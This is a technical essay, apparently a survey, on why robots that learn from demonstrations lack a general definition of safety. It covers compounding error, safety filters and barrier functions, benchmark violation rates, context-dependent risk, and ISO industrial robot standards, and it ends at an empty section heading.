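# Defining safety for robots that learn from demonstrations

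## How robots learn from demonstrations and what a safety constraint is

Imitation learning trains a robot to act by copying recorded examples of a task. A person performs the task several times, guiding the robot's arm by hand or steering it with a controller. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration. An algorithm then fits a rule, called a policy, to the demonstrations. The policy turns what the robot's sensors pick up into the robot's next action. The method is attractive mainly because people can show things they would struggle to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

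Imitation learning also lets end-users train robots. These are the people who own a robot or work beside it, and they usually have no background in robotics. An end-user who teaches a robot to carry a cup across a kitchen shows it where the cup should go, but usually doesn't specify what must not happen on the way. Roboticists have no agreed definition of when a policy learned this way is safe. Control engineers have precise mathematical methods for keeping a machine out of unsafe states, but these methods require someone to specify first which states are unsafe.

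### From recordings to a policy

For each moment of a demonstration, *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) stores an image with colour and depth, the demonstrator's command, and the image that followed. The command is a small displacement of the gripper. The recordings don't label anything as dangerous.

Demonstrations are also few. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) collected 40 demonstrations on a clear table and 45 with other candies lying around to teach a robot arm to pick up a candy and drop it in a bin. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, put the usual range for research studies at 50 to 300 per task, while the largest robot models train on orders of magnitude more. Robots in homes may have to learn from even fewer. In *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, slides on a project about robots that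 help older people stay in their homes, Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche warn that "even a dozen may be too many", and that nobody has a simulator of the user's kitchen to practise in.

Behaviour cloning, the standard form of imitation learning, treats the recordings as a curve-fitting problem. Training searches for the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the average squared gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's action as small as possible:

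$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\|^2$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the demonstrator's action at that observation, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The formula has no term for consequences, so it penalises a one-centimetre error in a command equally whether the gripper drifts towards bare table or towards a wine glass.

Squared error also works badly when demonstrations show different ways to do the same task. If half of them pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the average command steers the robot into the vase. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives this averaging as a reason to use diffusion and flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into an action over several small steps and so can settle on one side. In flow matching, training blends a demonstrated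 action $a$ with noise $z$ in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction $a - z$ from the noise to the action. Diffusion and flow-matching policies are now the most popular kind, but this explanation of their advantage may be wrong. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both, and regression did about as well on nearly all tasks except high-precision ones such as tight insertions. The paper attributes the remaining advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps with noise added during training, and it found no sign of distinct alternative actions, even in situations chosen for their ambiguity. Under either explanation, diffusion and flow policies learn from the same demonstrations as regression and get no extra information about harm.

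### How small errors grow

Training measures the policy's error in situations the demonstrator reached. When the robot runs alone, its own actions determine which situations it meets next. If it grasps a cup a few millimetres off, the cup sits crooked in the gripper and the camera image is unlike any in the recordings. The policy's next action is then close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the robot even further from the situations it was trained on. Roboticists call the difference between the situations in training and those the robot meets distribution shift, and they call the build-up of mistakes compounding error. Low error on the recordings is therefore weak evidence that the robot will perform well when it runs alone.

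Human demonstrations probably make the problem worse. Park and Levine hypothesise that such demonstrations are very narrowly distributed, with people following much tighter paths than a computer script with random noise would. Someone who is good at a task seldom makes a bad grasp, so they seldom show how to recover from one.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, state the problem as a gap between two quantities. On-expert error, $J_{\text{demo}}$, adds up how far the policy's commands differ from the demonstrator's along the demonstrator's own path. Trajectory error, $J_{\text{traj}}$, adds up how far the robot's states and commands differ from the demonstrator's when the robot acts by itself. Errors compound exponentially over $T$ steps if, up to a constant,

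$$J_{\text{traj}} \;\ge\; C^{\,T} J_{\text{demo}} \quad\text{for some } C > 1.$$

To get a feel for this, take $C = 1.05$ and 100 steps. The factor is already about 130.

How fast the error grows depends on the kind of problem. For tasks with a finite number of possible states, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that the error can grow with the square of the task's length, roughly because a learner that makes one mistake may never recover. The error can grow faster for robots, which move through continuous space. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially, even though the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from the demonstrations alone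 can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. These results cover the hardest cases, and the error may grow much more slowly in a given kitchen task.

Practitioners have remedies, but each has a drawback. Most current policies predict a chunk of actions and carry it out without checking the camera between actions. In two simulated tasks, Park and Levine found that policies choosing one action at a time almost completely failed, while chunks of 25 worked. At their simulator's 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 means half a second of motion without new camera input. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents exponential growth in errors when the underlying system is stable, and that adding noise to the robot's motion during the demonstrations helps when it isn't. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes another standard method, DAgger, in which the robot runs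 its half-trained policy while an expert supplies the correct action for each state it strays into, and then retrains on the enlarged data. Few end-users seem likely to tolerate added noise or DAgger, because the noise shakes the arm while they are trying to pour, and DAgger requires them to supervise a robot that is making mistakes.

The problem occurs on real robots. One of the candy-sorting policies that Ahmed and colleagues trained succeeded in 68% of trials under the conditions of the demonstrations, but in 50% when the robot started from new positions and was pushed partway through.

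### Task reward, safety constraint and failure set

A robot that drops a candy has failed its task without harming anyone, and a robot can also complete its task but cause damage along the way. Control theory uses a few precise terms to distinguish task failure from harm.

The state $x$ contains enough information about the robot and its surroundings to predict what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the robot, the cup, the table, and a person's hand. The policy receives only part of this information, because a camera image doesn't show all of it. The action $a$ is what the robot can set at each control cycle, such as the speed of the gripper. A task reward is a score for getting the job done. A safety constraint is a condition on states or actions that the robot must not violate, regardless of the task reward. Engineers usually write it as an inequality, $c(x,a) \le 0$.

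The last two differ because a reward allows trade-offs. A robot that maximises reward minus a penalty for spills will accept some spills if moving faster adds enough reward. A hard constraint forbids spills regardless of the reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes one softer version, common in reinforcement learning, in which the expected total of violations must stay below a budget. That bounds the average over many runs, so the robot could still tip over a kettle in any one of them.

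The failure set is the set of states in which the harm or violation has already happened. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give examples such as a drone that has fallen out of the sky or an artificial limb that has forced its user's joint past its range. Industrial safety standards define harm broadly as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, point out that turning this definition into a complete specification is impractical in an open environment, because designers cannot foresee every situation.

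### Safe now and safe from now on

Staying out of the failure set at this instant is not enough. Suppose a gripper carries a cup towards the edge of a table, and the failure set is every state in which the gripper has passed the edge. The gripper moves at 40 centimetres per second and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. It needs 8 centimetres to stop. If it is 5 centimetres from the edge, nothing has gone wrong yet and nothing can prevent it: even under full braking, the cup crosses the edge at about 24 centimetres per second. (States like this one, where failure is already unavoidable, make up what control theorists call the backward reachable tube.)

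Engineers want a control-invariant set, a set of states in which the robot can always remain by choosing suitable actions. If such a set contains no failure states, the robot can stay safe indefinitely from anywhere inside it. For this gripper, with distance $d$ to the edge, speed $v$ towards it and maximum braking $b$, the set contains every state with $d \ge v^2/2b$. Keeping the robot still gives a trivial control-invariant set, but Hsu and colleagues note that it is hard to find one large enough to be useful.

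A safety filter then checks each action the policy proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot in the safe set. The policy still does the task, and the filter needs no knowledge of what the task is. One popular way to build a filter uses a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the rule, which in its simplest form limits how fast $h$ may fall:

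$$\dot h(x,a) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The rule allows $h$ to drop quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

For the table edge, assume for simplicity that the gripper follows speed commands at once, so that braking distance no longer matters. Let $h$ be the distance to the edge. Moving towards the edge at speed $v$ makes $h$ fall at rate $v$, so the rule becomes $v \le \alpha h$. Take $\alpha = 2$ per second and a policy that keeps asking for 50 centimetres per second:

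| Distance to the edge | Highest speed allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 60 cm/s | passes the command unchanged |
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | slows the gripper to 20 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 2 cm/s | slows it to 2 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 cm/s | stops it |

The gripper slows down smoothly and never crosses the edge, even if the policy keeps commanding it to move that way. If a knock pushes it 1 centimetre past the edge, $h$ is negative and the same rule requires it to move back at 2 centimetres per second or more. The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. At $\alpha = 10$, the filter would not change the policy's commands until the gripper was 5 centimetres from the edge. It would then brake hard, which works only if the motors can slow the gripper that quickly.

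### What a filter needs in advance

Before any of this worked, somebody had to decide that the edge matters and write down $h$. The guarantee covers only that edge, so it doesn't protect a glass standing in the gripper's path. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the general point that a certified set means physical safety only if it excludes every failure state.

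The filter also needs a model of how the robot moves, in general $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)a$, to compute the rate of change of $h$. If the robot has real momentum, $h$ must also account for stopping distance, with a form like $d - v^2/2b$. An error in the braking limit $b$ then makes the safe set wrong. For example, if a full jug replaces the cup and halves $b$, the stopping distance doubles to 16 centimetres.

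Schoellig and colleagues describe two other kinds of filter. One computes the largest possible safe set ahead of time, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The other, a predictive filter, allows an action only if it can find a backup path from the resulting state to a known safe region. Both still need to be given the constraint and rely on a model to predict where the robot will go.

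Filters on imitation policies work well when engineers can supply all this. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) applied one to policies for a simulated maze, simulated manipulation in clutter, and a real arm carrying a bottle among wine glasses. Collision rates fell from 5–35% to zero. The filter received the obstacles, the true state of the robot, the poses of the relevant objects and a geometric model of the arm. The paper also found that some of the best-scoring policies scored well because they often violated the safety constraints, and they did markedly worse once the filter prevented those violations.

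A few dozen end-user demonstrations don't contain the safety constraint or a model of the robot and its surroundings. Ahmed and colleagues call building a reliable model from such limited and noisy data highly non-trivial. One reason may be that, as in the table-edge example, a person moving a cup calmly never brakes as hard as the arm can, so the braking limit $b$ does not appear in the recordings.

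Demonstrations also don't show what the safety constraint is. Suppose every demonstration keeps the cup at least 10 centimetres from the table's edge. The demonstrator may have been avoiding the edge, or the shortest path to the sink may have happened to run down the middle of the table. If all the demonstrations were safe, the failure set could be any collection of states that none of them visited. Those unvisited states include the air beyond the edge, but also safe parts of the table that nobody had a reason to cross.

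## Why there is no general definition of a safe learned policy

Demonstrations leave open which states the robot must avoid, and roboticists have no general rule that would settle the matter. Ahmed and colleagues give three reasons why safety methods from control theory are hard to apply to robots that end-users teach:

1. End-users will teach a wide range of tasks, and there is no consensus on what makes a learned policy safe. Nobody can therefore write down the constraints before training.
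2. Even for a single task, the constraints often depend on context (a spilled jar matters more in an older person's home than in a factory), so they are hard to extract from demonstrations.
3. A small set of noisy demonstrations doesn't yield a reliable model of how the robot and its surroundings move.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as physically safe if it never enters the failure set, and credits the generality of this definition with decades of progress in control. But the definition doesn't specify what belongs in the failure set, such as whether a cracked egg does. With an open range of tasks and changing contexts, nobody knows what to include.

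### Tasks that nobody has thought of yet

An engineer who programs a robot to weld car doors can study the weld, the door and the workplace before switching the robot on. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) pointed out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that safety assessment for robots working beside people relied on having the hardware, software, workplace and task in finished form. When a robot learns tasks "on the fly", its operator chooses the task after the assessors have left. Eder and colleagues concluded that every newly taught task needs its own assurance, and suggested doing part of the work with monitors that check the robot's behaviour at runtime. Someone would still have to encode the requirements for the monitors to check.

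Larger training sets haven't removed the problem. Sinha and colleagues discuss generalist robots, which follow open-ended instructions in many settings, and describe common-sense constraints that they call semantic safety. For example, a robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or leave a blanket on a space heater. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and extremely hard even to choose a state that could express them. A state made up of positions and speeds can be used to calculate the distance from a gripper to a table edge, but it doesn't include whether someone has a peanut allergy.

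A constraint may also become known only after the robot is in use. An owner might notice after a week that the robot puts hot pans on a plastic tray. Even if the owner can say exactly what it should do instead, changing the failure set typically means redesigning or retraining the safety filter, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), and few owners can do that.

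### What demonstrations leave out about physics

The arm is easier to model than the things it touches, because its manufacturer usually knows its masses and motor limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the contact dynamics of liquids and soft objects as analytically intractable, so engineers learn them from data. The survey calls filters built on these learned models indispensable in practice, although they come without strict guarantees.

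To learn the consequences of failure, a robot needs data that includes failures, which skilled demonstrators rarely provide. Sinha and colleagues observe that most data collection gathers only expert successes, and that recording dangerous situations may endanger people and robots. A learned world model, which predicts what the robot would observe after an action, could in principle simulate the missing failures. But these models predict poorly in situations they weren't trained on, so they are least reliable for the failures they would need to simulate.

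The lack of a model mostly makes safety harder to enforce. A person can specify "don't spill the milk" without knowing fluid dynamics, but a safety filter needs a model to determine when a spill has become inevitable.

### No collisions and no excessive force

The most familiar candidate for a general definition is that a safe robot hits nothing and presses on nothing too hard. This definition permits some harmful behaviour and forbids some necessary behaviour, although compliance is easy to measure and seems to require no knowledge of the task.

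*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that must move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher off the table. The paper also cites an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop takes longer, so if a person steps in front of the robot, it must brake earlier to avoid both the collision and the spill.

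Some people would object to a robot's behaviour even if the robot didn't hit or spill anything. *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots*, a workshop at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, gives the example of a robot that moves a knife across the counter near your hand while helping you cook. Some users would find this too risky even though the knife never touches them.

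A robot can't pick up a can without touching it. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) therefore uses one mode in which the gripper may touch things and another, for transport, in which all contact is forbidden. The robot takes the mode as an input, so a person or a program has to identify which part of the task it is doing. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that robots which only avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people can't work with them. Permitting contact below a force limit helps, but the right limit depends on the person. The paper's example is a premature infant, for whom force limits on the head and airway need separate evidence.

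For all these gaps, checking for collisions reveals a lot that success rates hide. Jung and colleagues showed this in 2024 with RAIL, their filter for imitation policies. The policy proposes its next 32 actions but carries out only the first 8 or 16 before planning again. For each batch, the filter computes an outer bound on the space the arm will sweep through and checks it against the obstacles. It also checks that the arm could still come to a safe stop afterwards. If either check fails, the arm follows the stopping plan from the previous round. In one simulated task, an arm had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin. Jung and colleagues tested two popular imitation methods, Diffusion Policy and ACT, with five training seeds each and 50 runs per seed:

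| Policy | Runs that succeeded | Runs that succeeded without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 78% | 58% |
| Diffusion Policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% |
| ACT | 74% | 62% |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% |

About a quarter of Diffusion Policy's successes involved a violation, because the policy had learned to push the clutter aside even though all 184 demonstrations were safe. With the filter, Diffusion Policy completed more runs safely but took nearly twice as many steps, while ACT completed slightly fewer safely. The filter's effect also varied between versions of the same method. Among eight versions of ACT that executed 16 actions at a time, the change in safe success ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 4.

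Newer and much larger policies have the same problem. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Fifteen of them averaged above 90% success on simulated tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. On simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), policies with extra training on safety-annotated data broke safety rules in 6–21% of their successful runs. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.9% of all runs completed the task but violated a safety requirement. These percentages aren't comparable because each benchmark defines violations differently.

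### Satisfying a list of constraints

If a fixed rule about collisions is too crude, engineers could list constraints for each task, such as keeping a cup level or checking a lamp's cord before pulling, and call a policy safe when it satisfies all of them.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, show how far a careful list can go. They wrote ten rule templates for kitchen and household work in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of them is

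$$\Box\,(\text{ObjReleased} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{Settled}),$$

which means that at every moment, if the robot has released an object, the object must eventually come to rest. Another forbids touching clean things after raw food until the robot has sanitised whatever touched it. A single camera image can't show whether the robot has obeyed that rule, because a contaminated gripper may look clean.

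Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to write separate rules for every object, so they attach the rules to properties such as "fragile" or "microwavable". Their catalogue covers 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with 60 properties. Once someone has recorded a new object's properties, the existing rules apply to it, which helps cover some tasks that the rule-writers didn't foresee.

But a safety rule that works for one task can fail for another. The workshop organisers observe that breaking an egg is unacceptable while grocery shopping and necessary when cooking an omelette. The egg is equally fragile in both cases, so a rule based on fragility alone will be wrong for one of them.

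Fan and colleagues make such exceptions in their benchmark. One rule forbids tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees, but they switch it off for putting a bottle into a wine rack, which requires tilting. When one step of a multi-step task conflicts with a rule, they drop that rule for the whole run, so they can miss a dangerous tilt in another step. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. The policies may all do this task dangerously, or the task may be impossible without the contact that the rule forbids. Fan and colleagues treat this as a decision about the specification, which their measurements can reveal but can't settle.

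Researchers can decide which behaviors count as unsafe in a benchmark by watching the videos. When someone invents a new task at home, only the end-user can make that decision, and they probably don't know that the robot has a list of unsafe behaviors.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

A definition based on the demonstrations would not need a list. Under this definition, the robot is safe only while it stays near situations that the demonstrator reached.

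*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses a neural network to turn observations into vectors of numbers, and treats the region marked out by the vectors from expert demonstrations as safe. A second network predicts where the robot's actions will lead, and the method adjusts the actions to keep the predicted vectors in that region. This made policies more robust in simulation and on real robots. However, the method needed data beyond the expert demonstrations, because Sun and Song trained the second network partly on runs of an imperfect policy.

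Keeping a robot close to its demonstrations seems a good remedy for compounding error, but it is a faulty definition of safety. It would class a harmless situation as unsafe just because it is unfamiliar, as when a new tablecloth changes the camera image. It would also class dangerous behaviour as safe if the demonstrator did it. If the demonstrator always reaches across a lit burner for the salt, a robot that stays close to the demonstrations will do the same. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) states that reducing imitation error can make unsafe behaviour less likely, but explicitly assumes that the demonstrations are themselves safe.

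Jung and colleagues trained a policy to steer a simulated robot through a maze, using data that included collisions with the walls. The policy reached the goal in every run, but only 15% of runs were free of safety violations. With RAIL, 97% of runs in the medium-sized maze reached the goal safely.

Even if a demonstration is safe, the motion a robot learns from it may not be. Eder and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand and grip differed from the person's, so its hand moved quite differently. They conclude that assessors may need to examine the learned motion even if the demonstration was safe.

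### Privileged information

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the few existing works on safe imitation learning are much less useful outside the laboratory because they rely on privileged information, meaning knowledge that demonstrations don't typically contain. In these works, researchers write the constraints by hand, define safety for one particular task, or obtain a model of the dynamics from a simulator or by letting the robot interact freely with a restricted environment.

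Their example of hand-written constraints is *SafeDiffuser* by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023). A diffusion planner starts with a random path and removes noise from it over many steps. SafeDiffuser changes each step just enough to satisfy the barrier rule from the table-edge example. The random path usually violates the constraint at first, but the rule moves it into the safe set before the planner finishes.

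It works well in simulation. For a walking robot under a low roof, the measured value of the constraint rose from −9.4, a clear violation, to 0, exactly on the limit. The average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93 in a manipulation task, where Xiao and colleagues suggest that respecting the joint limits prevented collisions.

The researchers chose every barrier function themselves, using ellipse-like shapes in a maze, the height of the roof and the arm's joint limits. They acknowledge that such specifications "may be unknown for planning tasks" and leave learning them from past trajectories to future work.

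RAIL depends on similar help. Jung and colleagues set the filter to ignore contact between the gripper and the can, and to forbid contact between the can and its surroundings while the arm placed it in the bin. Recent work often starts with a safety specification too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) requires the robot to remain in a safe set specified in advance, and notes that safety and success need not conflict when the behaviour that completes the task also satisfies the safety requirement. In the egg example, whether they conflict depends on who wrote the requirement and which task they had in mind.

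The complaint also applies, to a lesser degree, to Ahmed and colleagues' method, which defines safety through an execution guarantee based on task success. The method discards any gripper position below the known height of the table plus a margin, which is a hand-written constraint against hitting the table. It also assumes that the robot can move in any direction it needs to, which amounts to a simple model of the robot's dynamics. Both take much less work to provide than what RAIL and SafeDiffuser require. Perhaps the fairest test of privileged information is whether an end-user could supply it. Most people can measure a table, but very few can write a barrier function for a wine glass or build a simulator of their kitchen.

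### Starting with a universal core

An engineer might object that manufacturers could build in limits on collisions, forces and joint positions before selling the robot, because these limits apply to almost any arm in any building. The workshop's organisers agree that such mechanisms remain important, and the benchmarks suggest that current policies often break such rules.

There is decent evidence for starting this way. Fan and colleagues applied eight rules, mostly about contact, force and handling, to 58 tasks using only seven task templates and no task-specific exceptions. When they used the rules to generate training data for one tabletop policy, the proportion of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

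The objection seems right as engineering advice, but it doesn't supply a general definition, because a robot can satisfy the whole core and still cause harm. For example, it can gently lay a blanket on a space heater without a collision, and the blanket can catch fire later. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues argue that there is no clear boundary between physical and semantic safety.

Parts of the core also depend on the task. Joint limits come closest to being universal, since they protect the robot's hardware and it is hard to think of a household task that requires exceeding them. A force limit depends on whom the robot is touching. A collision rule must specify which objects the robot is supposed to touch, and the seven templates work only because someone has already classified each task.

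## How safety criteria change between homes, factories, tasks and people

A robot arm can safely swing fast through empty space, but the same swing is dangerous beside someone's hand. Students at Carnegie Mellon University use this example to show that safe behaviour depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the robot.

### Adding context to the constraint

A safety constraint on the state and action alone has the form $c(x,a) \le 0$. Context adds a third input. Machine-learning papers usually write $s$ for the state, and the formula here follows them:

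$$c(s,a,z) \le 0$$

The new input $z$ stands for the facts about place, task, objects and people that decide which safety constraints apply. A constraint depends on context if some action in some state is allowed in one context and forbidden in another:

$$c(s,a,z_1) \;\le\; 0 \;<\; c(s,a,z_2) \quad \text{for some } s, a, z_1, z_2.$$

The robot can't observe all of $z$, so an engineer can't just add it to the state and go back to an ordinary constraint. A camera can show a jar of clear liquid, but not whether the liquid is water or solvent. Nor can it show whether the next person to walk through the room has poor balance. Demonstrations recorded in one kitchen help little because $z$ is nearly the same in all of them, so they can't show how the constraint would change elsewhere.

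A cautious robot could obey the constraint in every context that it can't rule out:

$$\max_{z \in Z(o)} c(s,a,z) \le 0$$

Here $Z(o)$ is the set of contexts consistent with the observation $o$. Suppose a robot may carry an open jar at 0.6 metres per second if nobody could slip on a spill, but only 0.2 metres per second if someone could. A robot that can't tell which limit applies must use the lower one, so a 6-metre carry takes 30 seconds instead of 10.

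The safest way for a robot to stop can depend on what it is carrying. If someone steps in front of a robot carrying a jar of cold water, the robot should probably brake as hard as it can, since a splash does little harm. If the jar holds hot oil, braking that hard may throw oil over the person. A robot that doesn't know what is in the jar has no stopping rule that is best in both cases, unless it always moves slowly enough to stop gently in time.

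### Place, task, objects and people

This section separates four sources of variation because a robot would have to learn about each in a different way. The place and object examples in this table also come from the Carnegie Mellon project.

| Source | Two cases that differ in safety | What a camera may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pouring water into a cup, or pouring it near a power outlet | Who uses the room later |
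| Task | Breaking an egg for an omelette, or while shopping | What the user wants done |
| Objects | Lifting a rigid closed box, or an open container with something in it | Contents, weight, temperature |
| People | Pressing on a healthy adult's arm, or on a frail person's | Frailty, allergies, who is in the next room |

The place is usually the easiest to observe, and an owner can describe it once when setting up the robot. The task is harder to identify from a picture, but the robot may have an instruction or a demonstration that indicates it.

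An object's size can mislead both cameras and people about how dangerous it is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main international safety standards for robots. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A rule that allowed higher speeds for smaller loads would let a robot move the bolt faster than the tissues.

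The people at risk may not include the person who gave the demonstrations. Someone who teaches a robot to leave the laundry basket at the top of the stairs knows it will be there, but a visitor doesn't. People also differ in how much risk they will accept, even when they face the same danger.

These sources interact, so an engineer can't give each place or object a fixed safety score and add the scores up.

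### A jar of liquid in a home and in a factory

Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a robot that spills a jar of liquid, which matters more in an older adult's home than in a factory. They give no figures, so the numbers below are only meant to illustrate the comparison.

Let $p$ be the chance that the robot spills during one carry, $q$ the chance that a spill leads to an accident, and $h$ the chance that the accident badly hurts someone. The risk of serious injury per carry is

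$$R(z) = p \cdot q(z) \cdot h(z).$$

| Situation | Spill ($p$) | Accident after a spill ($q$) | Serious injury after an accident ($h$) | Risk per carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, older adult's home | 0.02 | 0.3 (someone steps in it) | 0.1 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Water, marked-off factory floor | 0.02 | 0.01 (someone steps in it) | 0.01 | 2 in a million |
| Solvent, factory, near a hot machine | 0.02 | 0.2 (it catches fire) | 0.3 | 12 in 10,000 |

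With water, the risk in the home is 300 times the risk in the factory, although the robot spills equally often in both. At five carries a day, the expected rate is about one serious injury a year in the home and about one every 270 years in the factory. Similarly, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*).

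The formula also gives the spill rate that each setting can tolerate. If the highest acceptable risk per carry is $\varepsilon$, then

$$p \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{q(z)\,h(z)}.$$

To match the factory's 2 in a million, the home robot could spill only once in 15,000 carries, instead of once in 50. Engineers could hardly confirm that rate by testing, because they would need about 45,000 carries in a row without a spill to be 95% confident of it, which would take almost 25 years at five carries a day.

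Changing the context may be easier than improving the policy. If the robot stopped after a spill, called out a warning and waited until someone had mopped the floor, $q$ might fall from 0.3 to 0.03, and the risk would fall tenfold. Factories similarly mark off a floor and keep people away from it.

When the robot carries solvent near a hot machine, the ranking reverses, and the risk in the factory is twice the risk of carrying water in the home. The factory would still be riskier if the robot carried the same solvent through the older adult's hallway with nothing hot nearby, because the main danger there would still be slipping, at about 6 in 10,000 (ignoring the fumes). Homes therefore don't always need stricter limits than factories, and a robot that set its limit by building alone could choose the wrong one.

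$q$ and $h$ would be the hardest numbers to obtain. A robot could count its spills, but few owners could say how often someone in their house would step in one before noticing.

### Safety as acceptable risk

People who write safety standards for machines already treat safety as a question of risk in a particular context. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects*, a guide for writers of standards, sets the goal of "tolerable risk for people, property and the environment". It applies to workplaces, homes and recreation, and covers use by vulnerable consumers. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines *tolerable risk* (2013) as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". "Acceptable risk" means the same thing, according to a presentation on ISO's usage by Billarand (2022).

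The risk-based definition of safety differs from the one in control theory, where a safe robot never enters the failure set. Under the risk-based definition, a robot that spills once in 15,000 carries may count as safe. Engineers can combine the two by using a risk assessment to decide which constraints the robot needs and how reliably a safety filter must enforce them.

Context then matters twice, since it affects both how likely harm is and how much risk is acceptable:

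$$R(z) \le \varepsilon(z)$$

As an example of a changing limit, Billarand cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which uses different individual risk targets depending on how many people a cancer-causing chemical reaches. Similar judgements arise with robots, since a trained worker has some say over the risks of the job and a visiting grandchild has none. Society might therefore tolerate less risk to the child, even if both were equally likely to be hurt.

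Averaging over contexts can hide this. Suppose a manufacturer sells ten robots, one to the older adult above and nine to households where the risk is only 2 in a million per carry. The average risk is about 6 in 100,000, a tenth of the older adult's risk. If the manufacturer compared only the average with a single limit, it could approve a robot that is far too dangerous for one of its ten customers.

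### Industrial robots

In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the robot application, meaning the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment.

The split exists because hazards depend on what the robot does. ISO states in Part 2 that the sources of hazards are often unique to an application, and that applications vary too much for a complete list of significant hazards. Someone must therefore assess each application. The same arm might be acceptable beside a worker while it stacks boxes of tissues but need a fence while it handles hot bolts.

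The 2025 edition also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on robots that work alongside people. Sales brochures often call these machines collaborative robots, but ISO avoids the term because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. Part 2 includes an annex on limits for contact between robots and people, covering both sustained pressure and brief impacts. ISO labels the annex informative, meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

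ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that keep the public out and where the people present are working adults. Part 1 excludes consumer products for household use, healthcare robots and robots that lift people. It also excludes some factory hazards, including loads such as acids and molten metal, and potentially explosive surroundings. The solvent near the hot machine may well fall under one of these exclusions. If so, compliance with Part 1 would not cover the largest risk in the example, and whoever assesses the application would have to deal with it.

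This system works because a factory has someone to assess the risks. Nelson Shea (2025), herself the compliance officer of a robot manufacturer, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that most of the 160 experts in the group behind the revision came from industry. Manufacturers and the firms that install robots should understand a risk assessment written by their peers, but few households could carry one out.

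### Service robots

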